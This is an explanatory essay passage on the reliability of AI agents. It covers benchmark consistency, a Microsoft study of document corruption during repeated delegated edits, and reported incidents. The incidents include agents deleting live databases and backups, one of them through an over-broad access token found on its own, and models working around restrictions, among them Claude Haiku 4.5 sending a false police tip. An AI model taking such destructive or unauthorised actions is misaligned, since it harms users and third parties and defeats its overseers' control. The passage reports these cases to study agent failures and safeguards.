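Their results also weaken the common argument that small error rates multiply at every step of a long job. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, so if errors were independent, it should have completed 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, of jobs with 20 subtasks. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grader did not check every intermediate step. The rest probably reflects the same clustering as before, because an agent that can handle the early part of a job tends to handle the later part too.

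The agents were much worse at noticing that something had gone wrong. On the 20-subtask jobs that at least one model could complete, 219 runs failed, and the agent asked for clarification or reported that it was blocked in only seven of them. In 169 of the failed runs, the agent made all the right changes but then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all of these 169 runs came from two of the simulated businesses, so they may reflect those tasks more than agents in general.

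A model with a higher average score is not always more consistent. On the difficult programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude solved more tasks at least once in five runs (47, against 36 for Astra), but Astra solved more tasks in all five (15, against nine for Claude). Someone who can check several attempts would do better with Claude, while someone who gets only one attempt at a familiar kind of task might prefer Astra.

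Harsher conditions expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared models on ordinary tasks and on the same tasks with hazards added. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, a drop of 46.7 points, while that of the five weakest fell by 24.5 points. The strongest models had more successes to lose, and across all the models, only about half of the tasks solved under ordinary conditions were still solved with hazards added. Retrying would not have fixed most of these failures, because every model tested repeatedly lost more tasks outright than to inconsistency. The faults in the Princeton study may have been too mild to expose such weaknesses.

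GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones. A company that chose its agent by average accuracy would not have chosen the one that performed best on the hazardous tasks.

### When one bad edit does most of the damage

None of these tests measures how much is lost when an agent fails. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, comes closer. It tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

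The method needs no answer key, because every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. The model gets each instruction in a new session, without access to earlier versions of the file. After ten round trips, or 20 steps, a program compares the result with the original and scores it out of 100. The program compares meaning rather than wording, so in a recipe it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but not 800 g.

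The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over the 20 steps, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Most of the loss came in a few sudden drops. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points, and these failures caused about 80% or more of the total loss.

Their figures let us separate how often models had critical failures from how much they lost when they did. The last column shows the part of each model's total loss due to critical failures, divided by the number of runs that had one.

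| Model | Score after 20 steps | Runs with a critical failure | Approximate loss per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 96% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 69% | 48 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 50% | 47 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38% | 43 points |

GPT-4o failed more often and more severely than the four newer models. Among those four, the share of runs with a critical failure fell from 69% to 38%, while the loss in those runs stayed between 42 and 48 points. The better models improved mainly by failing in fewer runs, and their critical failures still damaged the document about as much.

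The damage may also have become harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. A bookkeeper would probably notice that half the ledger was missing, but might not notice that some amounts were wrong.

Models scored lower on larger documents. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools for reading files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points. The main exception was Python programs, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. An agent's ability to write good code is therefore not good evidence that an organisation can trust it with its documents.

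Microsoft's researchers later warned against reading too much into these figures. Their *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a stress test with simplified tools and little human checking between steps. Commercial products can add checks that catch some of this damage. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's models may do considerably better. Because critical failures occurred in 38% of runs, the study provides little evidence about rare failures.

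### How agents' failures came to light

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a user's live database. The assistant had permission to change the database, and the only safeguard was an instruction, which it did not follow. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, made the deletion public within days. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

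In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's storage at Railway, a cloud provider. The agent then deleted the live data with a single command, for which Railway did not require confirmation.

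The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so they were deleted too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour may not give the real cause, but the faults in the setup are clear. Crane blamed the token's broad permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups more than the model. Narrower permissions would have prevented this loss whichever model was running.

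Such accidents still happen with more capable models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average in Li and colleagues' tests, reportedly destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test database. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups recovered only part of the data. The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, by an agent with access to a production server.

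Some failures are much harder to notice than a missing database. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It needed no special authority, only access to the live internet.

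The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal, but detecting and reporting this one took about two months. Fortune reported that the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If a developer that studies its own models closely can miss such an action for two months, an ordinary customer could easily miss one for longer.

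### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

As with the takeovers in California's road tests, a count of these incidents means little unless we also know how much the agents were used. Suppose the press reports 10 deleted databases one year and 20 the next. If companies used agents equally in both years, the rate doubled. If they used them ten times as much in the second year, the rate fell by 80%. But if the press also went from reporting every deletion to reporting only a fifth of them, because they were no longer news, then the actual number rose from 10 to 100 and the rate did not change.

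For this reason, Pan and colleagues use accounts of incidents only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. They recommend public registries that record how many agents are in use and how many hours they work or tool calls they make. The right unit for measuring use depends on the failure. For deleted databases, it might be the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to delete one, since an agent that can only read files cannot delete a database.

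People also use better models differently. Suppose a new agent makes severe errors a tenth as often as the old one, so a company gives it 20 times as many tasks. The number of severe errors doubles. If the company also moves the agent from test copies to live systems, each error may cost much more, and the company's losses will rise even though the agent is safer per task.
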